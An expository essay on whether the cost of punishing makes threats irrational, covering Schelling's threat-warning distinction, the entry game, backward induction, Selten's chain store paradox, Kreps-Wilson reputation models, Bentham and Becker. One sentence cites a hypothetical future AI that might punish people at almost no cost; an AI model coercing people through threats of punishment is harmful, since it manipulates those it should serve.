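# Does the cost of punishing make threats of punishment irrational?

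## Threats of punishment and the cost of carrying them out

A threat of punishment is a declared or understood intention to harm someone if they act in a certain way. A firm may threaten a newcomer with a price war, or a union may threaten to strike over a few cents an hour. Often the punishment would also harm the threatener. A price war reduces the profits of the firm that starts it, and strikers lose their wages. By the time the threatener has to decide whether to punish, the target has already done what the threat was meant to prevent, and punishing cannot undo it. Some argue that such threats are therefore empty, because a rational agent would never harm itself to carry out a punishment that gains it nothing, and anyone who understands this can ignore the agent's threats. This argument belongs partly to game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and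 partly to decision theory, which studies what a single agent has most reason to do.

### Threats, warnings and promises

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) used the word "threat" only for cases in which someone says that he will do, if the other party acts in a certain way, what he would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. If the speaker would want to act anyway, Schelling proposed the word "warning". A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning. If he says that he will shoot, he is making a threat, since he would presumably rather not. A warning only has to convey true information about what the speaker wants, but a threat has to convince a hearer who can see that the speaker would be better off backing down.

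*Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018), an ethical study of ultimatums between states, borrows an example from Martin Gunderson in which intention, not cost, separates a threat from a warning. A dancer who tells his partner that he will accidentally step on her foot unless she keeps time is warning her, but if he says he will do it on purpose, he is threatening her. The same study reports Robert Nozick's point that people can threaten while secretly hoping that the target will resist, and a state can threaten to annex land it has always wanted. In ordinary English, these are all threats. But the puzzle about rationality arises only for threats in Schelling's narrower sense, since in these other cases the threatener loses nothing by going ahead.

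A promise resembles a threat in that the person making it undertakes to do something he may later prefer not to do, but the other party usually welcomes what is promised. Schelling thought this distinction failed in some cases and suggested defining a promise as a commitment that the other party can enforce or release as he chooses. Many threats fail unless a promise goes with them. A government that threatens to pursue spies relentlessly will not get them to surrender unless it also promises immunity to those who come forward, because otherwise surrender is no safer than hiding.

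People can make a threat without stating it, by massing troops at a border or by insinuation. According to Schiller, in *Is that a threat?*, all threats aim to change the conditions under which someone else decides. His example is a friend who says he will go home if the others buy tickets for a film he dislikes, although neither he nor the others want the evening to end that way. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, distinguish a threat as a message from a threat as a choice, meaning a harmful move that a player has available whether or not anyone mentions it. Much of game theory deals only with the harmful move. The players in its standard models do not communicate, so the target looks at what the other side could do and works out whether it would do it.

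### The entry game

In the standard model, an incumbent firm has a market to itself, and a second firm, the entrant, decides whether to come in. The incumbent has a decision to make only if the entrant comes in. It can then acquiesce and share the market, or fight, for instance by cutting prices until both firms lose money. Reinhard Selten used this as one round of a longer game about a chain store. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, give payoffs for the single round that include the following as a special case.

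| What happens | Entrant's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 0 | 2 |
| The entrant comes in and the incumbent acquiesces | 1/2 | 0 |
| The entrant comes in and the incumbent fights | −1/2 | −1 |

The order of the figures matters more than their exact values. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Extensive games*, describe the same situation without numbers: a price war is the worst outcome for both firms, the entrant does best when the incumbent cooperates, and the incumbent would most like to remain alone in the market.

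The cost of punishing is what the incumbent gives up by fighting instead of letting the matter rest, which is 0 minus −1, or 1. The entrant also loses 1, since it gets −1/2 instead of 1/2. The game theorists Luce and Raiffa tied plausible threats to the formula "This will hurt you more than it hurts me", which these equal losses do not meet. Schelling disagreed. He observed that if I threaten to blow my brains out over your new suit unless you hand me the last slice of toast, you will hand it over or not depending on whether you think I have arranged to have no choice. The harm to me affects your decision only by giving you a reason to doubt my threat.

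A strategy is a plan that specifies what a player will do at every point where they might have to move, including points that play may never reach. The entrant's strategies are to enter or to stay out. The incumbent's are "acquiesce if the entrant comes in" and "fight if the entrant comes in". The Nobel Prize (2005) notes on that year's economics award define a Nash equilibrium as a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which each is optimal against the others, so no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

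Two of the four possible pairs of plans pass this test. If the entrant enters and the incumbent plans to acquiesce, the entrant gets 1/2 instead of the 0 it would get by staying out, and the incumbent gets 0 instead of the −1 it would get by fighting, so neither gains by changing. If the entrant stays out and the incumbent plans to fight, the entrant gets 0 instead of the −1/2 it would get by entering. The incumbent gets 2 under either plan, because its plan takes effect only if the entrant enters, so it gains nothing by changing. The other two pairs fail. If the entrant stays out and the incumbent plans to acquiesce, the entrant would do better by entering. If the entrant enters and the incumbent plans to fight, the result is a price war, and each firm would do better by changing its plan.

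(If plans may involve chance, there are further equilibria in which the entrant stays out. Should the incumbent fight with probability *q*, entering is worth 1/2 − *q* to the entrant on average, so staying out is a best reply whenever *q* is at least one half. A threat can deter without being certain.)

In the equilibrium with no entry, the incumbent gets its best outcome and loses nothing by planning to fight, as long as the entrant stays out. Yet Kreps and Wilson call this equilibrium less plausible than the other one, because it depends on the entrant expecting the incumbent to respond irrationally to entry. If the entrant did come in, the incumbent would have to choose between a payoff of 0 for accepting entry and −1 for fighting it.

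### Backward induction and credible threats

Backward induction applies this objection systematically. Giacomo Bonanno's textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) presents it as an algorithm that finds the last player's best choice, replaces that choice with its result, and repeats the step for each earlier move until it reaches the start of the game. The entry game takes two steps. If the entrant enters, the incumbent gets 0 from acquiescing and −1 from fighting, so it acquiesces. The entrant can foresee this, so it enters, because entering gives it 1/2 and staying out gives it 0.

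Selten supplied the matching idea of equilibrium in 1965. A subgame is the part of a game that starts from some point and contains everything that could follow. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) defines a set of strategies as a subgame perfect equilibrium if it induces a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. The entry game has two subgames, the whole game and the smaller one that begins once the entrant has come in, where only the incumbent has a choice. The plan to fight is not optimal in the smaller game, so entry followed by acquiescence is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, even though the plan to fight is part of a Nash equilibrium of the whole game. The University of Bonn's *Prof. em. Dr. Dr. h. c. mult. Reinhard Selten* credits his papers of 1965 and 1975, which earned him a share of the 1994 Nobel Prize, with drastically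 reducing the set of Nash equilibria by excluding threats that are not credible.

In everyday use, a threat is credible if the target has good reason to believe the threatener would carry it out. Game theorists usually apply a stricter test, which is whether carrying it out would be the threatener's best choice at the time. The two tests agree if the entrant knows the incumbent's payoffs and believes the incumbent is rational, but otherwise they can give different results. For example, an entrant that mistakenly put the chance of a fight above one half would stay out, and the incumbent would keep its market even though it would have given way if the entrant had come in.

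Whether it is irrational to carry out a threat also depends on what the payoffs include. Bonanno gives the example of two business partners, Amy and Beth, who are dividing assets worth $100,000. Amy can offer an even split or a split of 70 to 30 in her own favour. If Beth refuses, they go to court, where she can expect $20,000 after legal fees. If Beth cares only about money, backward induction shows that she will accept $30,000 and that Amy will therefore offer no more. But Beth may care enough about fairness to give up $10,000 to teach Amy a lesson, in which case refusing is her best choice and Amy should offer the even split. Payoffs in a game are supposed to record how a player ranks the outcomes, all things considered. The incumbent's payoff of −1 therefore already includes any satisfaction it takes in the fight, which is not enough to make up for the loss.

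### Three questions about punishing

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether it is rational to punish after the fact, whether it is rational to threaten punishment, and whether it is rational to become the kind of agent that punishes. If the incumbent would not fight, it does not follow that it should not threaten to fight, and neither claim shows that a fighting temperament would be useless to it.

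On the figures above, punishing after the fact is a choice between −1 and 0, and the incumbent should acquiesce.

Threatening happens before punishing and has different effects. Suppose that the entrant will come in if the incumbent says nothing. If the incumbent loses nothing by speaking and can quietly back down later, a bluff cannot lower its payoff within this one encounter and may raise it by 2. If the incumbent cannot back down, the threat brings 2 if it works, which has probability *p*, and −1 if it fails. The average payoff is 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, against 0 for saying nothing, so the threat is worth making whenever *p* is more than one third. Schelling (1956) pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining* that the threatener has no incentive to carry out the threat, either before the event or after it, but may well have an incentive to bind himself to do so, because "the threat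 and not its fulfillment gains the end".

The question of whether to become a punisher concerns character or, for a firm, its settled way of doing business. If an incumbent's owners are plainly vindictive, entrants may stay away without being threatened, in which case the firm collects 2 and never bears the loss of a fight. Schelling gives the example of a stranger who threatens to stab himself on the doorstep unless the householder gives him $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. A trait can therefore be worth having even if acting on it would always be a loss. It does not follow that an agent can acquire the trait at will, or that acting on it is rational because acquiring it was.

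These answers can differ because judgements made before and after entry compare different outcomes. Before the entrant chooses, the incumbent can compare a future with no entry, worth 2, with one in which it shares the market, worth 0. After entry, the incumbent has the same preferences but can no longer get the 2.

Sometimes a player's wishes also change. Dufwenberg and colleagues study a game in which one player can take $7 and leave the other $13, or take $17 and leave $3. If the first player takes $17, the second can accept the $3 or leave both with nothing. In their model, a second player who expected $13 but is offered only $3 becomes frustrated, and frustration makes hurting the first player attractive. If the frustration is strong enough, he prefers to punish. Had he expected $3 all along, he would have accepted it. When he chooses, he may want something he would not have wished for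 himself beforehand, so a theory of rational punishment has to specify which judgement counts.

### Causal decision theory and policy choice

Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act whose causal effects it expects, at the moment of choice, to be best. After entry, nothing the incumbent does can cause the entrant to have stayed out, so if fighting would have no further good effects, the incumbent should acquiesce. The theory does not rule out threats as such. If the incumbent could deter entry by taking some cheap step beforehand, it should do so, because that would cause the better result.

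Under policy choice, the agent picks the general rule of response that would have been best in advance and then follows it whatever has happened since. Philosophers call theories built on this idea updateless. If entrants can tell which rule the incumbent follows and respond to it, the rule "fight any entrant" yields the incumbent 2 and "give way" yields 0. The incumbent therefore adopts the fighting rule and, if someone enters anyway, fights at a loss. But against an entrant that would come in under either rule, fighting yields −1 and giving way yields 0, so policy choice, too, recommends giving way.

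The argument from cost holds that because punishing is irrational once a threat has failed, the threat was never worth believing. There are four main replies: that punishing changes how others behave later, that an agent can make its threat binding before the target chooses, that a rational agent keeps to a policy it was right to adopt, and that spite or anger can make punishing worth its cost.

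## The view that punishing after the fact is pure loss

The argument that a rational agent would never carry out a costly threat has five premises.

1. The target has already done what the threatener wanted to prevent.
2. Punishing the target cannot undo it.
3. Punishing uses up something the threatener values, such as money, time or goodwill.
4. A rational agent does not give up something it values and get nothing in return.
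5. The target knows all this, and knows that the threatener is rational.

The first four premises imply that the threatener will not punish. Together with the fifth, they also imply that the threat will not deter, because a target who can foresee that no punishment will follow has nothing to fear.

Either conclusion can be true without the other. A threatener that is certain to relent may still deter its target, because the target does not know this. A threat may also fail to deter when the threatener is determined to punish, because the target wrongly expects it to relent.

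How sure the target must be that the threatener will relent depends on the stakes. Suppose that the target gains *g* if it defies the threat and isn't punished, and loses *h* if it is. If the target puts the chance of punishment at *q*, its average gain from defiance is (1 − *q*)*g* − *qh*, which is positive only if *q* is below *g*/(*g* + *h*). In the entry game *g* and *h* are equal, so the threshold is one half. But if the target's possible loss is 99 times its possible gain, it has to be more than 99 per cent sure that the threatener will relent. Even given a proof that punishing would be irrational, the target has reason to defy such a threat only if it is nearly certain that the threatener is rational and that it has judged the threatener's interests correctly.

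### The case for the argument

On this view, even an incumbent that is neither timid nor short-sighted won't fight once a rival has entered its market, because fighting would only lower its payoff. Having threatened to fight doesn't change this, since the payoffs already include any harm the incumbent would suffer from breaking its word. The entrant can work this out by backward induction, so it enters.

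In a paper written in 1980, Robert Rosenthal considered finite games in which everyone knows the payoffs and sees every move. He argued that players should treat these games as one-player decision problems. At each move, a player should assign probabilities to the choices still to come and reason back from the end. After entry, the incumbent has no later choices to consider, and the entrant's decision is already fixed.

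A causal decision theorist agrees, since fighting now cannot change the entrant's decision to enter. The incumbent may wish it were the kind of firm that entrants fear, but fighting now cannot change what kind of firm it was when the entrant decided.

Similar reasoning appears in a much older debate about criminal law. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), started from the claim that "all punishment in itself is evil", and accepted it only where it promised to prevent some greater evil. He then set out four kinds of case in which the law should not punish:

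- Punishment is *groundless* if the act did no harm on the whole, for example because the person affected freely consented to it.
- It is *inefficacious* if it cannot prevent the harm. Bentham's examples include penalties laid down only after the act, penalties that nobody has made known, and offenders such as small children, whom the prospect of punishment does not influence.
- It is *unprofitable*, or too expensive, if it would do more harm than it prevented. This can happen when there are very many offenders, or when the community badly needs the services of one of them.
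- It is *needless* if something cheaper would work as well. Bentham thought that the way to deal with harmful doctrines was to argue against them. In a more recent example, *Economic Models of Crime and Punishment* points to evidence that targeted social spending could reduce crime as much as a large expansion of prisons.

Bentham counted more kinds of cost than the incumbent does. His legislator cares about everyone's happiness, so the cost of a punishment includes the offender's pain, his fear beforehand and the distress of people close to him. It even includes the frustration of people who obey the law but would like to do what it forbids.

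*The Rationale of Punishment* (1830) states most plainly that punishing can be pure loss. It says that if an offence were an isolated fact, the like of which would never recur, punishing it would be useless and "only adding one evil to another". Editors compiled the book from manuscripts that Bentham wrote mostly in the 1770s and translated part of it back into English from a French version, and Sverdlik warns in *Bentham's Project of Applied Ethics, c. 1780* (2025) that it is unclear how much of the wording is Bentham's own. Bentham agreed that punishing is a pure loss if no good comes of it, but he did not think that offences were isolated, and he thought that punishing them usually does some good. He held that the main purpose of punishment was to deter other people, and the book describes the pain it causes as "a capital hazarded in expectation of profit".

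McHugh (2008) writes in *Utilitarianism, Punishment, and Ideal Proportionality in Penal Law* that Bentham increasingly treated punishment in his later publications as an evil in itself, which an ideal society would do without. Even on that reading, real governments sometimes have to punish, because the alternative is worse.

### What a cost can show by itself

Punishing has a cost, so it is worthwhile only if some gain offsets that cost. Having a tooth filled is unpleasant and cannot undo the decay, but it may still be worthwhile because of what it prevents. The premises that the act is past and that punishing cannot change it rule out only one possible gain, which is undoing the act. The conclusion that punishing gains the threatener nothing requires further assumptions, which are not among the five premises.

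One assumption behind this view is that nobody who might offend in future, including the same target, will learn what the threatener did and draw conclusions from it. Bentham's isolated offence would fit this assumption.

The view also assumes that the threatener took no binding step beforehand. The cost of punishing includes only what the threatener could still save by relenting, so spending money early can make a threat credible. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, shows this with nuisance suits, which are meritless lawsuits that people bring in the hope of a settlement. Suppose a plaintiff would win $5,000 on average at a trial that would cost her $10,000, so her threat to go to trial is not credible. If she has already paid her lawyer $8,000 and cannot get it back, the trial will cost her only another $2,000, and she will go ahead.

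The argument also leaves out any value the threatener places on the punishment itself. People sometimes enjoy seeing an enemy suffer, and Bentham thought that even this wretched pleasure, taken by itself, was good while it lasted. Others may think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and be willing to bear a loss to see it happen.

These three assumptions are about the consequences of punishing, so if one is false, the payoffs change. The remaining assumption is that a rational agent has no reason to stand by a policy it adopted earlier. Someone who rejects it can accept that fighting yields −1 and acquiescing yields 0, and still deny that the incumbent should acquiesce. They dispute the fourth premise, that we should judge an act only by what the agent gets in return for it.

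As a defender of the argument might reply, the entry game makes most of these assumptions openly. It has only one entrant, it gives the incumbent no chance to bind itself, and its payoffs already include any satisfaction the incumbent would take in fighting. The argument therefore applies only to punishments that we already know will bring no gain. Whether a particular price war or prison sentence is one of them is a question of fact, which we can't answer just by knowing that it is expensive.

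### Whether the size of the cost matters

If being rational means choosing the act with the best results, punishing is rational only when the threatener can expect to gain more from it than it costs. If the threatener can expect to gain nothing, even the smallest cost makes punishing irrational.

If there is something to gain from punishing, whether it is worthwhile depends on how much it costs. Suppose a second entrant is waiting. It would certainly enter if the incumbent gave way to the first, but fighting the first would keep it out with probability *r*. Keeping a market is worth 2 more to the incumbent than sharing it, so *G* is 2*r*. If fighting costs 1, it is worthwhile when *r* is more than 0.5. If it costs 0.1, it is worthwhile when *r* is more than 0.05, and if it costs 3, it is never worthwhile.

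The argument applies even to a very powerful agent that could punish at almost no cost, such as the future AI whose possible punishments people argued about in 2010. If the agent has nothing to gain by punishing, even a tiny cost is reason enough not to. The argument fails only if the cost is exactly zero. If fighting gave the incumbent 0 instead of −1, it would be as good as acquiescing once the entrant had come in, and there would be a subgame perfect equilibrium in which the incumbent plans to fight and the entrant stays out. Even then, the incumbent would have no positive reason to fight.

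Power makes more difference when punishing brings some gain, because a powerful agent needs only a very small gain to make punishing worthwhile. A mild taste for revenge might be enough, or a slight chance that someone is watching. The cost argument therefore protects a target against such an agent only if *G* is zero or extremely close to it, which the target can seldom know.

Power also does not reduce every kind of cost. If the agent cares about the target's welfare, as Bentham's legislator would, the target's suffering is part of the cost, and it does not shrink as the agent's resources grow.

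### Economising on punishment

Bentham wanted legislators to prevent offences with as little suffering as possible, but this did not always mean punishing lightly. He warned that if a punishment is too small to outweigh the profit of the offence, people will commit the offence anyway, and the suffering of those who are caught will achieve nothing.

He also thought punishment could deter with less suffering if it looked more painful than it was. Onlookers respond to the appearance, so *The Rationale of Punishment* recommends making the real punishment as small as possible and the apparent one as great as possible. If hanging a man in effigy frightened people as much as hanging him in person, it would be foolish or cruel to hang him. Sverdlik describes the book's suggestion that a forger's hand be pierced with an iron pen whose visible part was thicker than the part that went through the hand.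 Sverdlik observes that offenders or officials might reveal the trick, and that legislators could hardly use it if they also published their reasons for each penalty.

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, turned this way of thinking into a mathematical model. He asked how much a society should spend on enforcing its laws and how severely it should punish, or, as he also put it, "how many offenders should go unpunished". His planner tries to minimise the total loss

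*L* = *D* + *C* + *bpfO*.

Here *D* is the net harm that offences do, and *C* is the cost of catching and convicting offenders. The last term is the cost of punishing them. *O* is the number of offences, *p* is the probability that an offence leads to a conviction, and *f* is what the punishment costs the offender, expressed in money. The factor *b* converts the offender's loss into the loss to society. For prison, *b* is more than 1 because the offender loses his freedom and other people pay for the guards and the building.

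Harsher punishment raises the cost of each conviction, but it may also reduce the number of offences. Suppose there are 100 offences, half of them lead to conviction, *f* is 10 and *b* is 1.5. Punishment then costs society 750. If raising *f* to 12 reduces offences to 70, the cost falls to 630, so the harsher policy costs less even before counting the harm it prevents. If offences fall only to 90, the cost rises to 810, and the planner must decide whether preventing ten offences is worth the extra 60.

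Becker found that when a form of punishment is more costly to society, the planner should use less of it on each offender, put more effort into catching offenders and tolerate more offences. The cost is therefore a reason to punish less, but not to stop punishing. If catching and punishing offenders cost nothing, and every offence did more harm than good, the best policy would be to set penalties high enough to prevent all offences, and the planner would never have to punish anyone.

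The pure-loss argument is a limiting case of this model. If offences did not respond to punishment, raising *f* would increase the last term and reduce nothing else. The best punishment would then be none for any *b* above zero.

In the model, the planner chooses *p* and *f* in advance for a whole stream of offences, and by assumption the courts carry out the sentences. Once they have convicted an offender, society could save *bf* by letting him go. The model therefore shows that a costly system of punishment can be worth having, but not that punishing would be rational if no one else would ever hear of it.

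Some punishments cost society very little. A fine moves money from the offender to someone else, so apart from the expense of collecting it, the recipient gains what the offender loses and *b* is about zero. By contrast, Becker reports that the United States spent about $1 billion a year in the mid-1960s on probation, parole and institutions, with daily costs per person ranging from $0.38 for adults on probation to $11 for juveniles in detention. Bentham favoured compulsory labour partly because the offender's work could pay to compensate the victim.

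A fine may leave whoever receives the money better off. The cost argument does not apply to a victim who gains this way. When he says that he will insist on payment, he is giving what Schelling calls a warning, because he would want to insist anyway.

But fines work only if someone can make the offender pay. Becker accepted that where the harm exceeds what offenders can afford, the law has to add prison or some other punishment, and the same is true of offenders who refuse to pay. The threat of a fine, which costs little to carry out, may then depend on the threat of a punishment that costs much more. Becker found the same difficulty among firms that agree to keep prices high. They would do best to fine any member that broke the agreement, but if they can't, they have to use methods such as price-cutting or violence, which hurt them as well. Similarly, the incumbent in the entry game can't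 make the entrant pay, so it can punish the entrant only by fighting at a loss.

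## The view that punishing pays through its effect on later behaviour

The entry game ends after one entrant, but most firms and governments expect to deal with other people afterwards, and those people may find out what happened to the last offender. On this view, the pure-loss argument leaves out what the punisher gains by deterring them. Kreps and Wilson quote the economist F. M. Scherer on the "demonstration effect" that sharp price cuts in one market can have on rivals in others.

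To anyone who runs a business this may seem obvious, but it is surprisingly hard to square with backward induction.

### The chain store paradox

Reinhard Selten set out the difficulty in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978). A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns, and in each town one local competitor may open a rival shop. The competitors decide one after another, and each knows what happened in the earlier towns. If a competitor stays out, he gets 1 and the chain store gets 5. If he enters, they get 2 each if the chain store cooperates and 0 each if it responds aggressively. Apart from the scale, these payoffs are nearly the same as in the entry game. If we subtract 1 from the competitor's payoffs and 2 from the chain store's, then halve them all, the competitor's payoffs match the entrant's exactly, and the chain store's differ from the incumbent's only when the competitor stays out,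 where it gets 3/2 instead of 2.

In the twentieth and last town, the chain store has no later competitors to deter, so it will cooperate with a competitor who opens a shop. The competitor can foresee this, so he opens one. In the nineteenth town, an aggressive response would cost the chain store 2 and could not change what happens in the twentieth, so the chain store cooperates there too, and the competitor, who can foresee this, comes in. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth town and to every town before it. All 20 competitors open shops, and the chain store collects 40 in total.

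It could apparently do much better by fighting anyone who came in before the last three towns. If the first 17 competitors believed it would, it would collect 17 × 5 + 3 × 2, or 91. Even if ten of them came in to test it and it fought them all, it would still get 41.

Selten accepted that the induction was sound, but he did not expect well-informed players to act on it, and he found it more plausible that deterrence would work. He called this a "disturbing disagreement" between theory and plausible behaviour, and explained it by the limits of human rationality. He proposed that people make decisions at the levels of routine, imagination and reasoning, so someone who follows the induction at the level of reasoning may still act on a decision reached at another level. This may explain why real shopkeepers fight, but it does not help a defender of punishment show that a fully rational agent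 would.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982) argue in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that the problem is what the induction assumes about the entrants' knowledge. Suppose the chain store has already fought 19 times. The induction still assumes that the last competitor is completely confident it will cooperate, although he was equally confident that it would never fight the first 19. He can remain confident only because the chain store's preferences are common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Entrants who have no doubt about those preferences to begin with can't learn anything from what the chain store does.

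In an early reply to Selten, *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, Rosenthal (1981) argued that entrants can never be certain what others will do. If people sometimes fail to choose what is best for them, and fail more often when less is at stake, the last competitor sees a small chance of a fight and is slightly less keen to enter. Fighting in the nineteenth town might therefore benefit the chain store, which lowers the net cost of fighting there and makes it a little more likely. The effect grows with each earlier town, until the early competitors expect a fight and stay out. Kreps and Wilson agreed with the diagnosis but thought it a weakness that the analyst had to guess how entrants would form their probabilities.

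### A small doubt about the incumbent

Kreps and Wilson instead gave the entrants a specific doubt and worked out how rational players would respond to it. An entrant gains *b* (unrelated to Becker's *b*) if it enters unopposed and loses 1 − *b* if the incumbent fights, where *b* is between 0 and 1. The incumbent gets *a* from a market nobody enters, 0 if it gives way and −1 if it fights. In the entry game, *a* is 2 and *b* is 1/2.

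The entrants think that the incumbent is probably ordinary, with these payoffs, but has a small chance of being tough. A tough incumbent prefers fighting to giving way, perhaps because its costs are lower than they appear or because it is spiteful and enjoys a fight. Only the incumbent knows which type it is. Kreps and Wilson number the entrants backwards, so if there are 20, entrant 20 moves first and entrant 1 moves last. Let *p* be the probability that the next entrant assigns to the incumbent being tough.

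Their solution excludes empty threats. They look for a sequential equilibrium, which extends Selten's idea to games where players are unsure of something. Each player's plan must be best at every point the game could reach, given what that player believes there. Where possible, players must also revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

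The calculation starts with the last entrant, who knows that a tough incumbent would fight and an ordinary one would give way. Entering is therefore worth *b* − *p* on average, so the last entrant stays out if *p* is more than *b*.

Now suppose that entrant 2 has come in. An ordinary incumbent that gives way shows that it is ordinary, and entrant 1 will come in as well. If *p* is already more than *b*, the incumbent fights, because it pays 1 and keeps a market worth *a*. (Kreps and Wilson mostly take *a* to be more than 1.)

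If *p* is less than *b*, an ordinary incumbent in equilibrium fights some of the time, just often enough that a fight raises *p* to exactly *b*. If it always fought, entrant 1 would learn nothing from a fight and would come in regardless. If it never fought, a single fight would prove that the incumbent was tough, and so would be well worth the cost. By Bayes's rule, a fight raises *p* to *b* only if the overall chance of a fight, counting both sorts of incumbent, is *p*/*b*. Entrant 2 stays out if *p*/*b* is more than *b*, that is, if *p* is more than *b*².

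Repeating the step for every entrant shows that entrant *n* stays out if *p* is more than *b*ⁿ and comes in if *p* is less. Because *b* is less than 1, these thresholds shrink quickly as *n* grows, so an entrant with many others behind it stays out even when *p* is very small.

The beliefs change as follows:

- If entrant *n* stays out, *p* does not change.
- If the incumbent fights, *p* rises to *b*ⁿ⁻¹, or stays where it was if it was already higher.
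- If the incumbent gives way even once, *p* falls to zero and stays there.

An entrant whose *p* is exactly at the threshold does equally well by entering or staying out. It stays out with probability 1/*a*, so the expected gain from fighting the previous entrant exactly equals the cost of 1.

### Twenty entrants

Kreps and Wilson illustrate the result with *b* = 1/2 and an initial doubt of 1/10. The thresholds are 1/16 for entrant 4, 1/8 for entrant 3, 1/4 for entrant 2 and 1/2 for entrant 1, who moves last. Since 1/10 is above 1/16 but below 1/8, entrant 4 and all earlier entrants stay out, and entrant 3 enters.

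With 20 entrants and *a* = 2, this means entrants 20 to 4 stay out, leaving the incumbent alone in 17 markets. An ordinary incumbent's expected payoff is 34 from those markets and 0 from the last three. If its payoffs were common knowledge, it would get 0 in total.

The incumbent gets the 34 without fighting, but only because it would fight if someone entered. Suppose entrant 20 came in by mistake. If an ordinary incumbent gave way, everyone else would come in and it would get 0. If it fought, it would lose 1 but keep out the next 16 entrants, for a total of 31. Punishing after the fact is plainly rational here, even though it can't undo the entry and loses money in that market.

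Deterrence weakens near the end. When entrant 3 comes in, an ordinary incumbent fights with probability 1/3. Since there is also a 1/10 chance that the incumbent is tough, entrant 3 faces a 0.4 chance of a fight overall, and it gains 0.1 on average by coming in. If there is a fight, *p* rises to 1/4, which is exactly entrant 2's threshold, and entrant 2 comes in half the time. If it does, an ordinary incumbent again fights with probability 1/3, and a second fight raises *p* to 1/2. Entrant 1 then also comes in half the time, and an ordinary incumbent gives way to it, because a reputation is worth nothing after the last entrant has moved.

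The initial doubt can be much smaller if the line of entrants is long enough. With 20 entrants and the same payoffs, the thresholds give these results:

| Initial doubt | Entrants who stay out | Ordinary incumbent's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 20 to 4 | 34 |
| 1 in 100 | 20 to 7 | 28 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 to 10 | 22 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 only | 2 |
| None | none | 0 |

If the doubt is halved, the incumbent loses roughly one more market. As the number of markets grows, an ordinary incumbent's average payoff per market approaches 2 with any nonzero doubt, however small.

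The entrants' stakes also matter. If an entrant gained 0.9 from coming in unopposed and lost only 0.1 in a fight, an initial doubt of 1 in 10 would deter only entrants with at least 21 others behind them, so the first entrant in a line of 20 would come in.

### How much depends on the doubt

Kreps and Wilson credit the economist Paul Milgrom with the point that entrants may stay out even if they all know that the incumbent is ordinary, as long as they are not sure that the others know it. Each then expects the incumbent to fight to protect its reputation with the rest. The induction requires common knowledge that the incumbent is ordinary, which 20 shopkeepers in different towns are unlikely to have.

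The solution is unique only if the entrants interpret fights sensibly. Kreps and Wilson give an example with two entrants and a 2/3 chance that the incumbent is tough. Even a tough incumbent gives way to the first entrant, because the second would take a fight as evidence of weakness. This is a sequential equilibrium, but they exclude it by requiring that fighting never make an incumbent look less tough.

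A deeper worry is that a modeller may be able to get almost any result by choosing a suitable small uncertainty. Kreps and Wilson suspected this themselves, and they admitted that game theory gives no basis for choosing one. Their model shows that punishing to build a reputation can be rational, but whether it is rational in a particular case depends on what people actually suspect of one another.

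The outcome also changes if both sides have a reputation to protect. In another of their models, a single rival can enter repeatedly, and the incumbent suspects that this rival may be the kind that would enter even if it meant a fight. The result resembles the game of chicken, with each side holding out in the hope that the other will give up first. With ten rounds left, the rival's surrender would be worth about 20 to an ordinary incumbent, so the incumbent is willing to lose 1 in another round if the chance of surrender is about one in twenty. Fights actually happen in this model and can last a long time. Once a fight is under way, an ordinary firm on either side gains nothing from it on average.

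Milgrom and Roberts independently reached similar conclusions by assuming a different uncertainty about the incumbent. In their model, the incumbent always loses by fighting in a single market, but entrants see a small chance that it follows a fixed rule, either to fight everyone or to share with everyone, whatever the cost. An ordinary incumbent can then gain by acting as if it followed the fighting rule. The model also allows for entrants who would come in even if they were certain of a fight. This makes it more realistic in one respect, since the incumbent sometimes has to spend money on a fight that fails to keep one entrant out in order to influence later ones. A reputation is worth more, and justifies a more expensive fight, the more markets lie ahead and the more the incumbent cares about future profits.

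They were answering economists who thought price wars irrational because they cost too much and because a rival would wait for prices to rise again. In their model, the incumbent only has to make entry less profitable than whatever else later entrants could do with their money. It doesn't have to recover its losses in the market where it fights, or even drive the rival out. As possible cases, they mentioned shipping lines that used "fighting ships" against newcomers, and the fierce price wars that broke out when Procter & Gamble took its Folger's coffee into the eastern United States against Maxwell House. They thought those wars might have had much to do with Procter & Gamble's decision not to enter New York City. But they conceded that in the shipping cases it is hard to tell whether anyone cut prices to frighten later entrants.

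Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, accepted that real entrants have doubts but was not satisfied with this as a solution to Selten's puzzle, which stipulates that they have none. He proposed modelling the game so that the incumbent chooses its response before learning whether the entrant has come in. Deterrence then becomes a sequential equilibrium even when everyone knows the payoffs. In Selten's figures, an incumbent that fought seven entrants and kept out the next nine would earn 45 from those nine markets alone, more than the 40 it would get by always cooperating. Trockel argued that changing the order makes no difference, since the response matters only if someone enters. But the change removes the point at which the incumbent knows it faces an entrant and must decide whether to lose money, and the pure-loss argument is about that decision.

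### Where the doubt comes from

The reputation argument depends on the possibility that some incumbents would fight entrants even with no reputation to gain. An ordinary incumbent gains by imitating them. It could not gain this way if entrants were certain that no such incumbents existed and that everyone else was certain too. Milgrom and Roberts suggested that some incumbents might have committed themselves to fighting, for instance by giving their managers contracts that reward it.

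Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, asked whether a rational incumbent would choose to bind itself in this way. In their model, there is a small chance that the incumbent can fix its responses for all the markets in advance. The entrants see its plan, but with a small chance of error. The model is otherwise the same as Kreps and Wilson's. Every entrant comes in and the incumbent never fights, so the reputation effect disappears completely.

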